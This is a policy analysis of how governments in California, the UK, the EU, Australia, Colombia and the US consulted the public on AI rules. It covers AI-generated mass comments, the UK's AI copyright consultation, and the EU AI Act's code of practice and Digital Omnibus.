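People could produce comments in bulk without AI. When the US communications regulator repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million using software that invented names and addresses. Such comments tend to be repetitive, which helps investigators find them.

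Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used one to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments received. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them. In a follow-up test, people did no better than chance at telling them from human comments.

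In 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to move homes away from gas heaters, and its board rejected the plan. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had generated the comments through an AI-powered campaign service. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written any comments. The gas industry was also campaigning against the plan, so the comments may not have decided the vote.

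California's duty to respond leaves agencies vulnerable to mass comments that software has varied. An agency can group 10,000 identical letters and answer them once. If software gives each letter a slightly different objection, staff have to work out which differences matter before grouping them, and a mistake could become grounds for a lawsuit. Checking that senders exist would help with false identities, but not with a real person who lets a program write six objections she has never thought about.

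AI could also help people the procedure now serves badly. Caputo proposes using it to explain technical material in plain terms and to let the public ask questions about large records easily, while agencies use it to process comments. An assistant could tell the driver whose app cut her hours that the final rule covers the allocation of work to employees but not to contractors, ask which she is, and help her object to that phrase. The agency would then have to answer her on a point it had to decide. It could have grouped a general complaint about unfair apps with hundreds of others. She would still have to supply the facts, because a fluent objection without them would give the agency more comments to sort through.

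### The five questions in California

Businesses dominated the early comments, and the public sessions and online hearings made it easier for others to take part. Most workers and tenants still depended on unions and advocacy groups to speak for them, as they would in most technical rulemakings.

The draft was open to major changes until the spring of 2025. By the time the public could comment on the narrower version, the board, the governor and many legislators had agreed on it, and the agency had a November deadline.

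The changes to the draft rules most benefited businesses whose software only advises a human decision-maker. People scored by that software lost rights the draft would have given them. People who face fully automated decisions kept most of their protection and gained a few clearer explanations.

The agency gave reasons for everything, but their quality varies. It dropped insurance and criminal justice "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time", and used nearly the same phrase for many other cuts. This shows who benefits, but not why a decision about someone's insurance needs less protection than one about their flat.

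If the agency had failed to answer a comment, the Office of Administrative Law could have sent the rules back, or a court could have struck them down. But the agency could reject a comment at little legal risk if it gave an answer. Privacy groups that wanted stronger rules had little reason to sue, because a win could have left Californians with no rules. The groups can try again, since board members said the rules could be revisited, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The agency also wrote that it may return to the definitions it narrowed, though no law requires it to.

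## The United Kingdom's consultation on AI and copyright

In March 2026 the British government gave up its preferred plan for letting AI companies train their systems on copyrighted work. Only 3 percent of respondents to its consultation had supported the plan. The responses may have influenced the decision, but so may the plan's determined opponents in Parliament and some very famous ones outside it. Ministers had also said they would go ahead only if they were confident that the plan would work.

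### No general duty, but a duty to be fair

British public bodies have no general duty to consult the people a measure will affect. They must consult if a statute requires it, or if people have a "legitimate expectation" of being consulted, as they did after the government promised to consult on nuclear power. But a public body that does consult must do it fairly.

The test for fairness comes from a 1985 case about Brent, a London borough that had decided to close two schools. The judge quashed the decision because Brent had not consulted the parents lawfully. He accepted four requirements that a barrister, Stephen Sedley, had proposed, and lawyers now call them the Gunning requirements, after the case:

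1. Officials must consult while their proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. They must give enough reasons for a proposal to let people consider it and respond intelligently.
3. They must allow adequate time for this.
4. They must conscientiously take the responses into account when they decide.

Lower courts used this test for almost 30 years before the UK Supreme Court approved it in *R (Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) calls this surprising. Central government had abolished a benefit that relieved poorer households of council tax, a local tax, and had told councils to design replacements with about 10 percent less money. Haringey, another London borough, proposed to pass the whole cut on to working-age claimants.

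Haringey did much of the consultation well. Its staff hand-delivered documents to all 36,000 households that received the benefit, and people had nearly three months to reply. But the documents presented the loss as an unavoidable result of the government's cut. They did not mention that Haringey could instead raise council tax, reduce services or draw on its reserves. Fifty-eight percent of English councils found other ways to cover at least part of the cut.

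All five judges held the consultation unlawful. Lord Wilson relied on fairness, because Haringey was asking some of its poorest residents to accept real hardship. Lord Reed relied on the statute's purpose, which was to let the public take part in the decision. People who don't know how a council's finances work could not do that without an outline of the realistic alternatives and the main reasons for the proposal. So officials must disclose rejected alternatives if people need to know about them to give a meaningful view, unless the statute indicates otherwise.

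Clayton (2015), in *Fairness, Consultation, and the Supreme Court*, saw "radical implications" in making public bodies consult on proposals they had already rejected. But the judges required only a brief mention of such proposals, and the consultation was still about the council's own scheme.

The claimants won only a declaration that the consultation was unlawful. The judges thought it disproportionate to order a new one because the scheme would soon have been running for two years. The consultation had still changed the scheme, since Haringey exempted disabled people partly in response to what residents wrote. Residents had some influence over who would bear the cut, which the questionnaire asked about, but none over whether benefit claimants should bear it at all.

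### Four options and a stated preference

The consultation on AI and copyright ran for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. Developers train AI models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. In the UK, anyone who copies copyrighted works to train a commercial model generally needs the owner's permission. An exception for "data mining", the automated analysis of large amounts of data, covers only non-commercial research.

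The government proposed to extend that exception to any purpose but let copyright owners opt out. Suppose an illustrator posts her drawings online. Under current law, a company training a commercial image generator in Britain needs a licence to copy them. Under the government's plan, it could copy them without one unless she had attached a notice that software can read. Even then, it might copy her drawings from sites where other people had posted them and she could not add the notice.

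The UK government set out four options and has published two sets of figures on the support for each. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) covers only people who used the online survey. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds those who replied by email.

| Option | Online survey only | Including emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
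| 1. Strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | 0.5% | "very low number" |
| 3. Allow data mining unless the owner opts out, with transparency rules (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through the survey. If officials did not reclassify any online answers, the two columns imply that roughly equal numbers of emails favoured options 0 and 1, and that many stated no preference. The two groups held fairly similar views, as many supporters of option 1 wanted to keep existing copyright law and make developers disclose what they had trained on.

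The government did not breach the Gunning requirements by announcing a preferred option, because a public body may consult on one. The online form for the Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* first asked whether people agreed that the opt-out was most likely to meet the government's objectives, then asked which option they preferred. That order slightly favours the government's plan, but unlike Haringey's residents, respondents could see the alternatives and choose one.

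### Why 88 percent of responses is not 88 percent of the public

People chose whether to respond to the consultation, and those with a lot at stake are more likely to do so, so these figures are not equivalent to a vote that the government lost heavily.

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 5,000 earn money from creative work. Nine in ten of these creators and four in ten of the other adults want compulsory licensing, for a total of 42.5 percent. One in ten creators responds to a consultation, but only one in a thousand of the other adults does. The council receives 595 responses, and 82 percent of them support compulsory licensing.

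Collecting more responses would not correct this. If ten times as many people in each group replied, the share would still be 82 percent, but it would look more convincing. Only a survey of a representative sample could estimate what the town thinks. The British public may well agree with the artists, but the consultation can't establish that.

The UK government acknowledged that the shares partly reflected the large number of creators who had responded. More than 3,000 responses used template letters or survey answers that organisations had circulated. People who send a template may feel as strongly as those who write their own response, but copies of the same template repeat the same arguments. Firms that only use AI had less reason to respond, and officials warned that the users who did might not represent every sector.

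The fourth Gunning requirement suits this kind of evidence because officials must consider what people wrote but need not count the responses. Kenya's Parliament hopes to sort submissions with AI, but the British government promised that a human would read every response without using AI, and about 80 officials did so.

Even though some groups were overrepresented, those officials learned that the plan had opponents on both sides, and what their objections were. Many individual creators argued that small creators would be the least likely to opt out, though AI competition could hurt them most. Several AI developers opposed the plan for nearly the opposite reason, predicting that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be of little use. OpenAI feared that each new training run would need another legal check for works whose owners had since opted out. Some technology groups supported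 the plan as a compromise.

### The Lords, the musicians and the 2026 report

While the consultation was open, Parliament was considering a bill on the use of data. The House of Lords, the unelected upper house, wanted the bill to include new copyright provisions, and the government did not. The law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* describes "drawn-out parliamentary 'ping-pong'", in which a bill goes back and forth between the houses until both accept the same text. Outside Parliament, Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the critics of the government's position, according to ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026).

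The two houses finally settled on a duty to report. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025 and gave ministers nine months to publish an assessment of each option's economic impact on copyright owners and AI developers, along with a report containing proposals on transparency, licensing, technical standards and enforcement. Parliament thus imposed a duty to give reasons much like the one Kenya's Supreme Court refused to find in the constitution, but it applied only once and did not oblige ministers to change the law.

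Ministers met with both industries and set up four working groups with more than 50 members. Technology secretary Liz Kendall announced the change of position on 18 March 2026, the day ministers published the report. Advanced Television's *UK begins AI copyright backdown* (2026) quotes her as saying "We have listened" and that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

The government did not adopt the most popular option either. It declined to extend copyright law to models trained abroad, because suppliers might then withdraw them from the British market. Small British firms build their products on those models. The government left the law on training unchanged and promised to gather more evidence. It did propose to abolish copyright in works that a computer generates without a human author, as most people who answered that question had wanted.

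The law firm Lewis Silkin sums up the outcome as "more consultation, for an indefinite period" in *Unfinished works UK government kicks AI copyright reform down the road* (2026). LexBlog points out that the government has not clearly ruled out the opt-out.

Little had changed by the autumn. In the petition *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked Parliament for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The petition passed 10,000 signatures, which entitled it to a government response, and in August the government replied that it was still considering the idea. In October Caroline Dinenage, the chair of a House of Commons committee, sent a minister a letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), asking who in government was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when ministers would start a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of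 a real person's voice or face), which they had scheduled for the summer.

### What changed the government's position

In its own explanation, the government cited the strong views in the consultation, the gaps in the evidence, and the pace of change in AI and in other countries. It did not say how much weight it gave to each.

An earlier consultation gives reason to doubt that the responses were decisive. Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024) reports that the previous government also consulted on this question, in 2021, and then chose a broader exception with no opt-out. It dropped that plan only after what Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright* calls "intense lobbying from the creative industries".

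Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise credits a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders in this case. But the effects of the campaign and the consultation are hard to separate, because campaigning organisations wrote the templates that thousands of people submitted to the consultation.

Parliament's role is easier to trace. Without the 2025 act, ministers could have put off a decision or published a much less detailed explanation. The act also required them to assess the economic effects, and they found little firm evidence that a new exception would bring much AI investment to Britain, which weakened the main argument for the opt-out. Ministers could still have reaffirmed their plan, but the Lords had already held up a bill over copyright and would probably have resisted one containing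 the opt-out too.

Litigation better explains why the government delayed changing the law on foreign-trained models than why it abandoned the copyright exception that many developers wanted. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a court ruled that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy in Britain, but only if it contained copies of protected works. It found no evidence that Stability's image generator did. The ruling came after the consultation had closed, and Getty's claim largely failed, which gave ministers no obvious reason to abandon the exception. But the ruling was under appeal, and more than 70 copyright cases had reportedly begun in the United States, so ministers had a reason to wait before changing the law on foreign-trained models.

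Organised opposition from the creative industries most likely forced the retreat, and the consultation was probably one of several ways that opposition reached ministers. The weak economic case made the plan easier to give up. The responses supplied detail and made the opposition hard to dismiss, but ministers might well have backed down without them, as their predecessors did.

### The five questions in the United Kingdom

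Creators and their organisations responded in large numbers, including many individuals, which is unusual for a technical subject. The general public was mostly absent, as were many businesses that use AI but do not develop it.

The government had a preferred plan, but the decision turned out to be open. It is less clear whether the decision was open from the beginning or became open only after the plan ran into problems.

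The consultation's main effect was that a rule stayed the same, so it fits only loosely with a definition of influence as a rule change that would not have happened otherwise. Copyright owners kept the right to refuse permission, but they did not get the disclosure rules that would help them find out who had used their work. Large AI companies lost little because they mostly train their models abroad, but small British developers find that harder and still need licences.

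The government gave its reasons in a 150-page report, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). The government's report groups arguments by theme and often names the organisations that made them. English law does not entitle an individual who raised an unusual point to a separate answer.

If ministers had ignored the responses, opponents could have asked a court to declare the consultation unlawful. But British courts can't void an act of Parliament, so if Parliament had passed the opt-out into law, a flawed consultation would not have invalidated it. The House of Lords was therefore a greater threat to ministers' plans than the courts were. The overdue consultation on digital replicas has even less legal protection, because a court would intervene only if ministers had promised it clearly enough to create a legitimate expectation.

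## The European Union: the AI Act's code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's founding treaty requires the European Commission to consult widely, a duty that British ministers don't have. But the EU's courts have rarely required the Commission to consult in any particular way. The Commission's two main consultations on AI rules since 2024 were very different. In the first, about 1,000 participants commented on a code of practice over roughly nine months. In the second, the Commission opened a call for evidence and, only nine weeks later, proposed postponing central parts of the EU's AI law.

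That law is the AI Act of 2024. The Commission, the EU's executive, has almost the sole right to propose laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, then amend and adopt them.

### What the duties require and who enforces them

Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to "carry out broad consultations with parties concerned". It sets no minimum period for comments and doesn't specify what officials must do with them. A protocol on subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where national governments can't do the job well enough, repeats the duty for proposed laws, except in cases of exceptional urgency. The Commission must justify any use of this exception in the proposal.

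The Commission's own Better Regulation rules normally require officials to publish an impact assessment and hold a public consultation if a proposal is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has more than one option. The assessment compares the options, and the consultation usually lasts 12 weeks. The rules allow exceptions for "political urgency" but don't define the term.

Article 56 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office invite national authorities and the companies that provide AI models to help draw up codes of practice. Civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process", but they have no right to take part.

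The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law, as Kenyan judges can, but it has been reluctant to do so because of poor preparation. In 2019 it dismissed a Czech challenge to a firearms directive that the Commission had proposed without an impact assessment, because lawmakers had enough information from other sources. Private individuals also struggle to bring a case, because someone who challenges an EU law directly must usually show that it affects her individually. A job applicant who objects to a delay in the AI Act is in the same position as every other applicant.

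It is less clear whether a court would enforce the Better Regulation rules, which the Commission says are not binding law. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) cites rulings that an institution limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct, and can't depart from them without good reasons. This principle resembles the "legitimate expectation" that let campaigners in Britain win their case over nuclear power.

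The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. Complainants don't need to show that a decision affected them personally. The Ombudsman can inspect files, question officials and make recommendations, but she can't annul a law or order the Commission to consult again.

### A code with a thousand participants

The AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It states many of these duties broadly, and the code of practice explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which the European Commission says involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other ways of showing it.

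On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited applications to take part in drafting the code. The office accepted model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry bodies, civil society organisations, copyright owners, academics and independent experts. Ordinary chatbot users had no obvious way to join, although a separate written consultation drew almost 430 submissions.

The participants formed a plenary with four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying risks, reducing risks, and companies' internal governance. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. Lacourt, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reports that the office chose them for their expertise and independence and also considered gender and geographical balance. Participants could speak at the meetings or send written comments within two weeks.

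The timetable was tight. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) records that the first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. The working groups began discussing it four days later, and written comments closed on 28 November. The second draft came out just before Christmas, with comments due in mid-January. The third came out in March 2025, and participants had 19 days to comment. The chairs published no fourth draft for comment before the final code appeared on 10 July.

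The number of participants also limited how much each could say aloud. If 250 people share a two-hour meeting equally, each gets less than 30 seconds. According to the European Commission, the chairs used interactive polls as well as questions and spoken comments, but a poll only records answers to questions the chairs thought to ask.

Model providers attended the working groups and also had their own workshops with the chairs, including one before the first draft. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. The Commission described the process as inclusive and transparent.

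There was a reasonable case for talking to providers separately. They must follow the code, and the chairs could hardly write workable commitments on testing without knowing how companies test their models. But the chairs could have got the same information in a workshop where critics could question it.

### Two provisions from first draft to final code

The table shows how two provisions changed across the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final version.

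| | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data obtained from another company | Make reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract for the data | Make reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever collected the data obeyed websites' machine-readable instructions | No separate commitment |
| Large-scale discrimination | One of the listed systemic risks | Moved to a list of further risks for possible consideration | Not one of the four risks every signatory must assess, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when looking for other risks |

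The change in the first row hurts copyright owners. Suppose a model provider buys a collection of news articles from a data broker that ignored publishers' instructions not to collect them. Under the first draft, the provider would have had to check for this before signing the contract. The final code still commits signatories to follow such instructions when they collect data themselves and to give copyright owners a way to complain, but it does much less for a publisher whose articles came through the broker.

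The commitment disappeared after the last draft that participants could comment on. Kenya's Supreme Court would probably have tolerated this if the change had come out of the consultation, but it is hard to tell whose request it met. In July 2025 a coalition of about 40 organisations of authors, publishers and other copyright owners rejected the final code, saying that it largely ignored their feedback. According to the Commission's summary accompanying the third draft, the chairs had answered such criticism in general terms, saying that they had to balance clear commitments with the flexibility to adapt as technology changed. That could explain why a commitment was loosely worded, but not why it was removed.

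The change on discrimination is easier to defend. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler models can also discriminate against job applicants. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested that the chairs were narrowing a law that elected politicians had agreed on. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process because the draft didn't cover threats to reliable information.

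The final code partly reversed this change. Signatories must follow a process for identifying further systemic risks, in which they have to consider fundamental rights, among other things. The objections may well have caused this, but the politicians' letter probably had more influence than a comment from one of a thousand participants.

Providers could also refuse to sign the code, which gave them bargaining power that didn't depend on the workshops. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code would apply to hardly anyone if most large providers stayed away, whereas a walkout by a civil society group would make the process somewhat less credible. The chairs knew this when they decided how much to ask for.

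The Commission says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so a publisher could ask for the lost commitment again. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the duties underlying the code, which makes its wording matter more than it did during the drafting.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

An omnibus is a law that amends several others. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It mainly postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, lending and education. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028.

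If a program rejects someone's job application in the autumn of 2026, the employer and the software's maker will not have to meet the duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight that would have applied by then. Those duties now take effect a year or more later.

The Commission consulted the public and businesses before proposing this. According to its explanatory memorandum, three consultations in spring 2025, on AI adoption, cybersecurity and data policy, included questions about simplifying the rules and drew 718 responses. A call for evidence on the whole digital package ran from 16 September to 14 October and drew 513. A separate survey drew responses from 106 small and medium-sized businesses. The Commission also held a "reality check", a meeting about how the rules work in practice, and many private meetings.

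The proposal followed on 19 November, 36 days after the call for evidence closed. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), describes the consultations as "quite brief". Francine Cunningham, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, told Euronews (2025) that the process "bypasses the usual impact assessments and consultations". She is right about the impact assessment but a little harsh about the consultations. The Commission asked for and received views on broad aims, but it didn't show people the amendments before proposing them.

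#### "Technical in nature"

The Commission wrote that it did not assess the impact of the amendments because they were "technical in nature" and there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, objects that the changes were substantive and that some could weaken the protection of fundamental rights.

The negotiations soon showed that there was more than one way to delay the high-risk duties. The Commission wanted them to start after it had confirmed that technical standards or other support were available, and by the two later dates at the latest. The Council and the Parliament's committees preferred to fix those dates in the law. Lawmakers could also have kept the original date for some uses, such as hiring, and postponed the rest. Each choice shifts burdens between businesses and the people their systems assess. The Commission estimated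 that the delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but it gave no comparable figure for the people who would wait longer for protection.

The Commission had a better argument about timing. The standards on how to comply were late, and several governments hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. If lawmakers had done nothing, companies would have faced legal duties in August 2026 without knowing how to meet them. That put Parliament and the Council under heavy pressure to agree, and the law took effect six days before the deadline.

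Still, much of this urgency was foreseeable. In May 2023, the Commission had asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Officials who saw the organisations falling behind could have started an impact assessment well before the autumn of 2025.

#### Who got what they asked for

Niestadt reports that several business representatives used the call for evidence to ask for a later start to the high-risk rules. Individual citizens and non-business organisations disputed the need for a delay, and smaller companies mostly wanted guidance and practical tools instead of legal changes. On the main question of whether to delay the rules, the Commission therefore sided with larger business interests.

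Something other than the consultation may have changed the Commission's mind. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman ruled one out. By November the Commission was proposing a delay. In between, it received the consultation responses, but it also held many private meetings, the standards fell further behind schedule, and Mario Draghi, whose report on Europe's economy had shaped the Commission's programme, called for a pause.

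A match between a request and the final law is also weak evidence of influence here because the request may repeat something already proposed. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, asked for fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the law contains those dates. But the Commission's proposal already included them as the latest possible dates. The association also asked for an extra year, rather than six months, to label AI-generated content on existing systems, while the Parliament's committees wanted only three months.

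Critics of the omnibus had more success after the Commission published its text. The AI Act requires providers to register a system with a listed use in a public database even if they have concluded that it is not high-risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. The Commission proposed deleting this duty. Civil society groups wrote to lawmakers in February 2026 asking them to restore it, and the EU's data protection authorities and a European doctors' association also objected. In March, both the Council and the Parliament's committees restored a simplified version of the duty in their negotiating positions.

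Registration matters because providers decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, and the register lets outsiders see that they have done so. We can't credit the letter alone, since the data protection authorities have more weight with lawmakers than most campaigners. But people could object to this deletion because they could finally read it. People responding to a call for evidence on "simplification" couldn't have identified it so precisely.

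Lawmakers also added bans that the Commission hadn't proposed. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, these cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. So the omnibus tightened some rules as well as loosening others, although the bans can't be attributed to the consultation.

### What the Ombudsman found about other urgent laws

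Six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three other sets of proposals, on companies' duties to prevent environmental and human rights harm, on migrant smuggling and on farming. The Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations for all three because it considered them urgent. Anjinho is not known to have ruled on the AI omnibus.

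The Commission gave very different reasons for urgency. For the farming law, it cited protests across Europe, some of them violent. It deliberately consulted only the four main farming organisations, and published its supporting evidence seven months after the law had passed. On corporate duties, it cited Europe's declining competitiveness, and gave its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment. The Commission's interpretation would allow it to treat anything as urgent if its leaders said so. Anjinho pointed out that a political priority is not the same as an emergency, though she accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly.

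The Commission promised to record and explain future exceptions. In April 2026 it added that, under its faster procedure, a call for evidence would be the main way to involve outsiders. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) questions this approach, because a call for evidence comes at the start, when officials have said little about what they might do. She thinks people should also be able to comment on the preferred options once officials have worked them out.

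That criticism applies closely to the AI omnibus, where the register only became an issue once people had read the proposal. But the Commission didn't rely on urgency to justify skipping the impact assessment for the omnibus, so a better definition of "urgent" wouldn't have helped. The Commission has also begun to separate major proposals from "targeted initiatives", which improve a law without significantly changing its aims. It could easily call another delay to the AI Act a targeted initiative. Anjinho said it was too early to judge what the new category would mean.

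She closed the three cases on 23 June 2026 and said she would monitor what the Commission did next. The complainants thought the Commission's promises were too vague. Other groups have since complained to her about an omnibus proposal on food and animal feed. The Good Lobby's *The Food & Feed Omnibus proposal challenged before the EU Ombudsman* says that the only consultation before that proposal consisted of a page and a half of text, which drew more than 6,440 comments in four weeks.

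A separate inquiry does concern AI. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* describes a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory that CEN and CENELEC were writing the AI Act's standards without enough transparency or balance. Companies that follow such standards can generally presume that they comply with the law, so a committee's definition of adequate testing may matter more to a job applicant than the wording of the act. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Anjinho asked the Commission to make the writing of these standards more transparent.

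### Article 19 of the Council of Europe's convention

The EU has also signed the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states. Article 19 requires each party to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI systems are, "as appropriate, duly considered through public discussion and multistakeholder consultation" in the light of their social, economic, legal, ethical, environmental and other relevant implications.

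Almost every part of this lets governments do very little. A party only has to "seek to ensure" the discussion "as appropriate". The article doesn't say what counts as an important question, set a comment period or require governments to give reasons, and it gives no individual a right to take part. A government that held one conference on AI and jobs could plausibly claim to have complied. The parties review each other's progress through reports and meetings, and the convention creates no court that could find a breach.

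Article 19 has one advantage over most duties to consult, because it covers questions as well as draft rules. It could support a public debate on whether police should use facial recognition at all, before any ministry has written a bill.

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. Article 19 binds only signatories that ratify the convention. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

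### The five questions in the European Union

Organisations provided most of the input on both the code and the omnibus. The code's participants were far more varied than the people who usually comment on technical rules, but they needed an affiliation or expertise to take part. The Commission sometimes convenes panels of citizens chosen by lottery, but it didn't do so for either.

The code's wording could still change until late in the drafting, within limits set by the AI Act and by what providers would sign. People commented on the omnibus before there was a text, and the Commission then presented the text as if there were no alternatives. After that, critics could affect only the decisions of Parliament and the Council.

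The final code requires less of model providers regarding other companies' data than the first draft did. Businesses that make or use high-risk systems got more time to comply. Critics got some attention to fundamental rights restored in the code and won lawmakers' support for the register.

The chairs explained their general approach but didn't have to answer each participant, so unlike a commenter in California, a publisher can't look up why its proposal failed. The Commission's staff document on the omnibus summarised what respondents had said. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that staff documents for urgent proposals would always include such a summary, but in April it left the summary out of its list of minimum contents for these documents.

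If the Commission ignores what people tell it, they can complain to the Ombudsman without hiring a lawyer, and she may expose failings that a court would never examine. But she can't restore their chance to influence the law. The farming rules had been in force for more than two years when she closed that case.

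## Open calls for comment on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States

Governments often ask for public comments on AI when no law requires them to. They usually do this before drafting a binding rule, so a court has nothing to strike down if they ignore the comments. Even so, Australia's government published a detailed response to the comments and planned new rules partly because of them, though it dropped the plan after a change of minister.

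### Three calls and 909 responses

Aaronson and Moreno compared three open calls whose responses are public. Australia's industry department published a discussion paper on whether existing laws could deal with AI. Colombia's science ministry asked for views on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically and sustainably. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, asked about open model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model or alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards.

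| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Written responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals | Academia (57.5%) | Individuals (about 74%) |
| What the government published next | Interim response, January 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 |

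Aaronson and Moreno put five questions of their own to each government:

- How and when did it approach the public?
- What background material did it supply?
- Did it try to reach a broad cross-section of people?
- Who took part?
- Did it show that it had used the feedback?

To find out who took part, the researchers listed the respondents and grouped them by how they described themselves. They then placed each government on a version of the IAP2 spectrum with two extra levels, "Acknowledge" and "Responsive", between "Consult" and "Involve". All three governments reached "Acknowledge" but not "Responsive".

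The groupings are inexact. Aaronson and Moreno counted 161 individuals among the 447 submissions that Australia published, or 36 percent. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) puts the share at about 20 percent. The government could also count 63 confidential submissions, but even if none came from individuals, 161 would still be almost a third of the total. The government must have distinguished individuals from organisations differently than Aaronson and Moreno did.

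### Who answered

Australia received about one response for every 50,000 residents, Colombia one for every 700,000 and the United States one for every million. Aaronson and Moreno count these low numbers as a failure, but who was missing matters more, as it did in Britain's copyright consultation. Only three of Colombia's 73 respondents came from civil society organisations, while 42 came from academia.

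Colombia's ministry made it hard for anyone else to take part. It released the draft two days before the call opened, did not attach it to the announcement, and did not mention the call on social media until five days before the deadline. One respondent complained of trouble finding the draft.

NTIA allowed more time, but it publicised the call mainly through the Federal Register and speeches at Washington think tanks. Its notice contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Individuals sent most of the comments, but Aaronson and Moreno think the call mainly reached people who already had a stake in the dispute over open models.

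Australia tried harder to involve the public. It accepted written submissions for two months and held an online town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for about 200. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had used automated calculations to unlawfully claim debts from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made Australians more willing to comment on AI.

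### Whether officials used the comments

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments "really took the comments they received and changed policies". But their fifth question was whether a government showed that it had used the feedback, which is a test of openness. A government could fail that test even if it had quietly adopted a good suggestion.

Colombia might be such a case. The government published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. It credited the public with improving the text, but kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. When Aaronson and Moreno asked about this, the ministry replied by email that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. That is possible, since officials could read 73 forms in a day or two and then reword an objective or add a priority. But they could hardly have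 reconsidered the whole plan in six days, and they had already consulted academics and industry leaders on it. A list of edits, with the comment that prompted each, would have shown what the public changed.

There is less evidence from the United States. In a speech on 21 March 2024, Alan Davidson, then the head of NTIA, said the agency had "listened to concerns" raised in the consultation. He did not say what the concerns were, and people still had six days to comment. Aaronson and Moreno found that NTIA's report mentioned the call for comment but did not show how the comments had influenced the report.

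NTIA's report advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to keep monitoring the risks. This broadly suited both the anonymous commenters, who had strongly favoured open models, and companies that publish their weights. NTIA may already have favoured this approach before it read the comments. People who ask a government not to act can seldom prove that they influenced its decision, as with Britain's copyright law.

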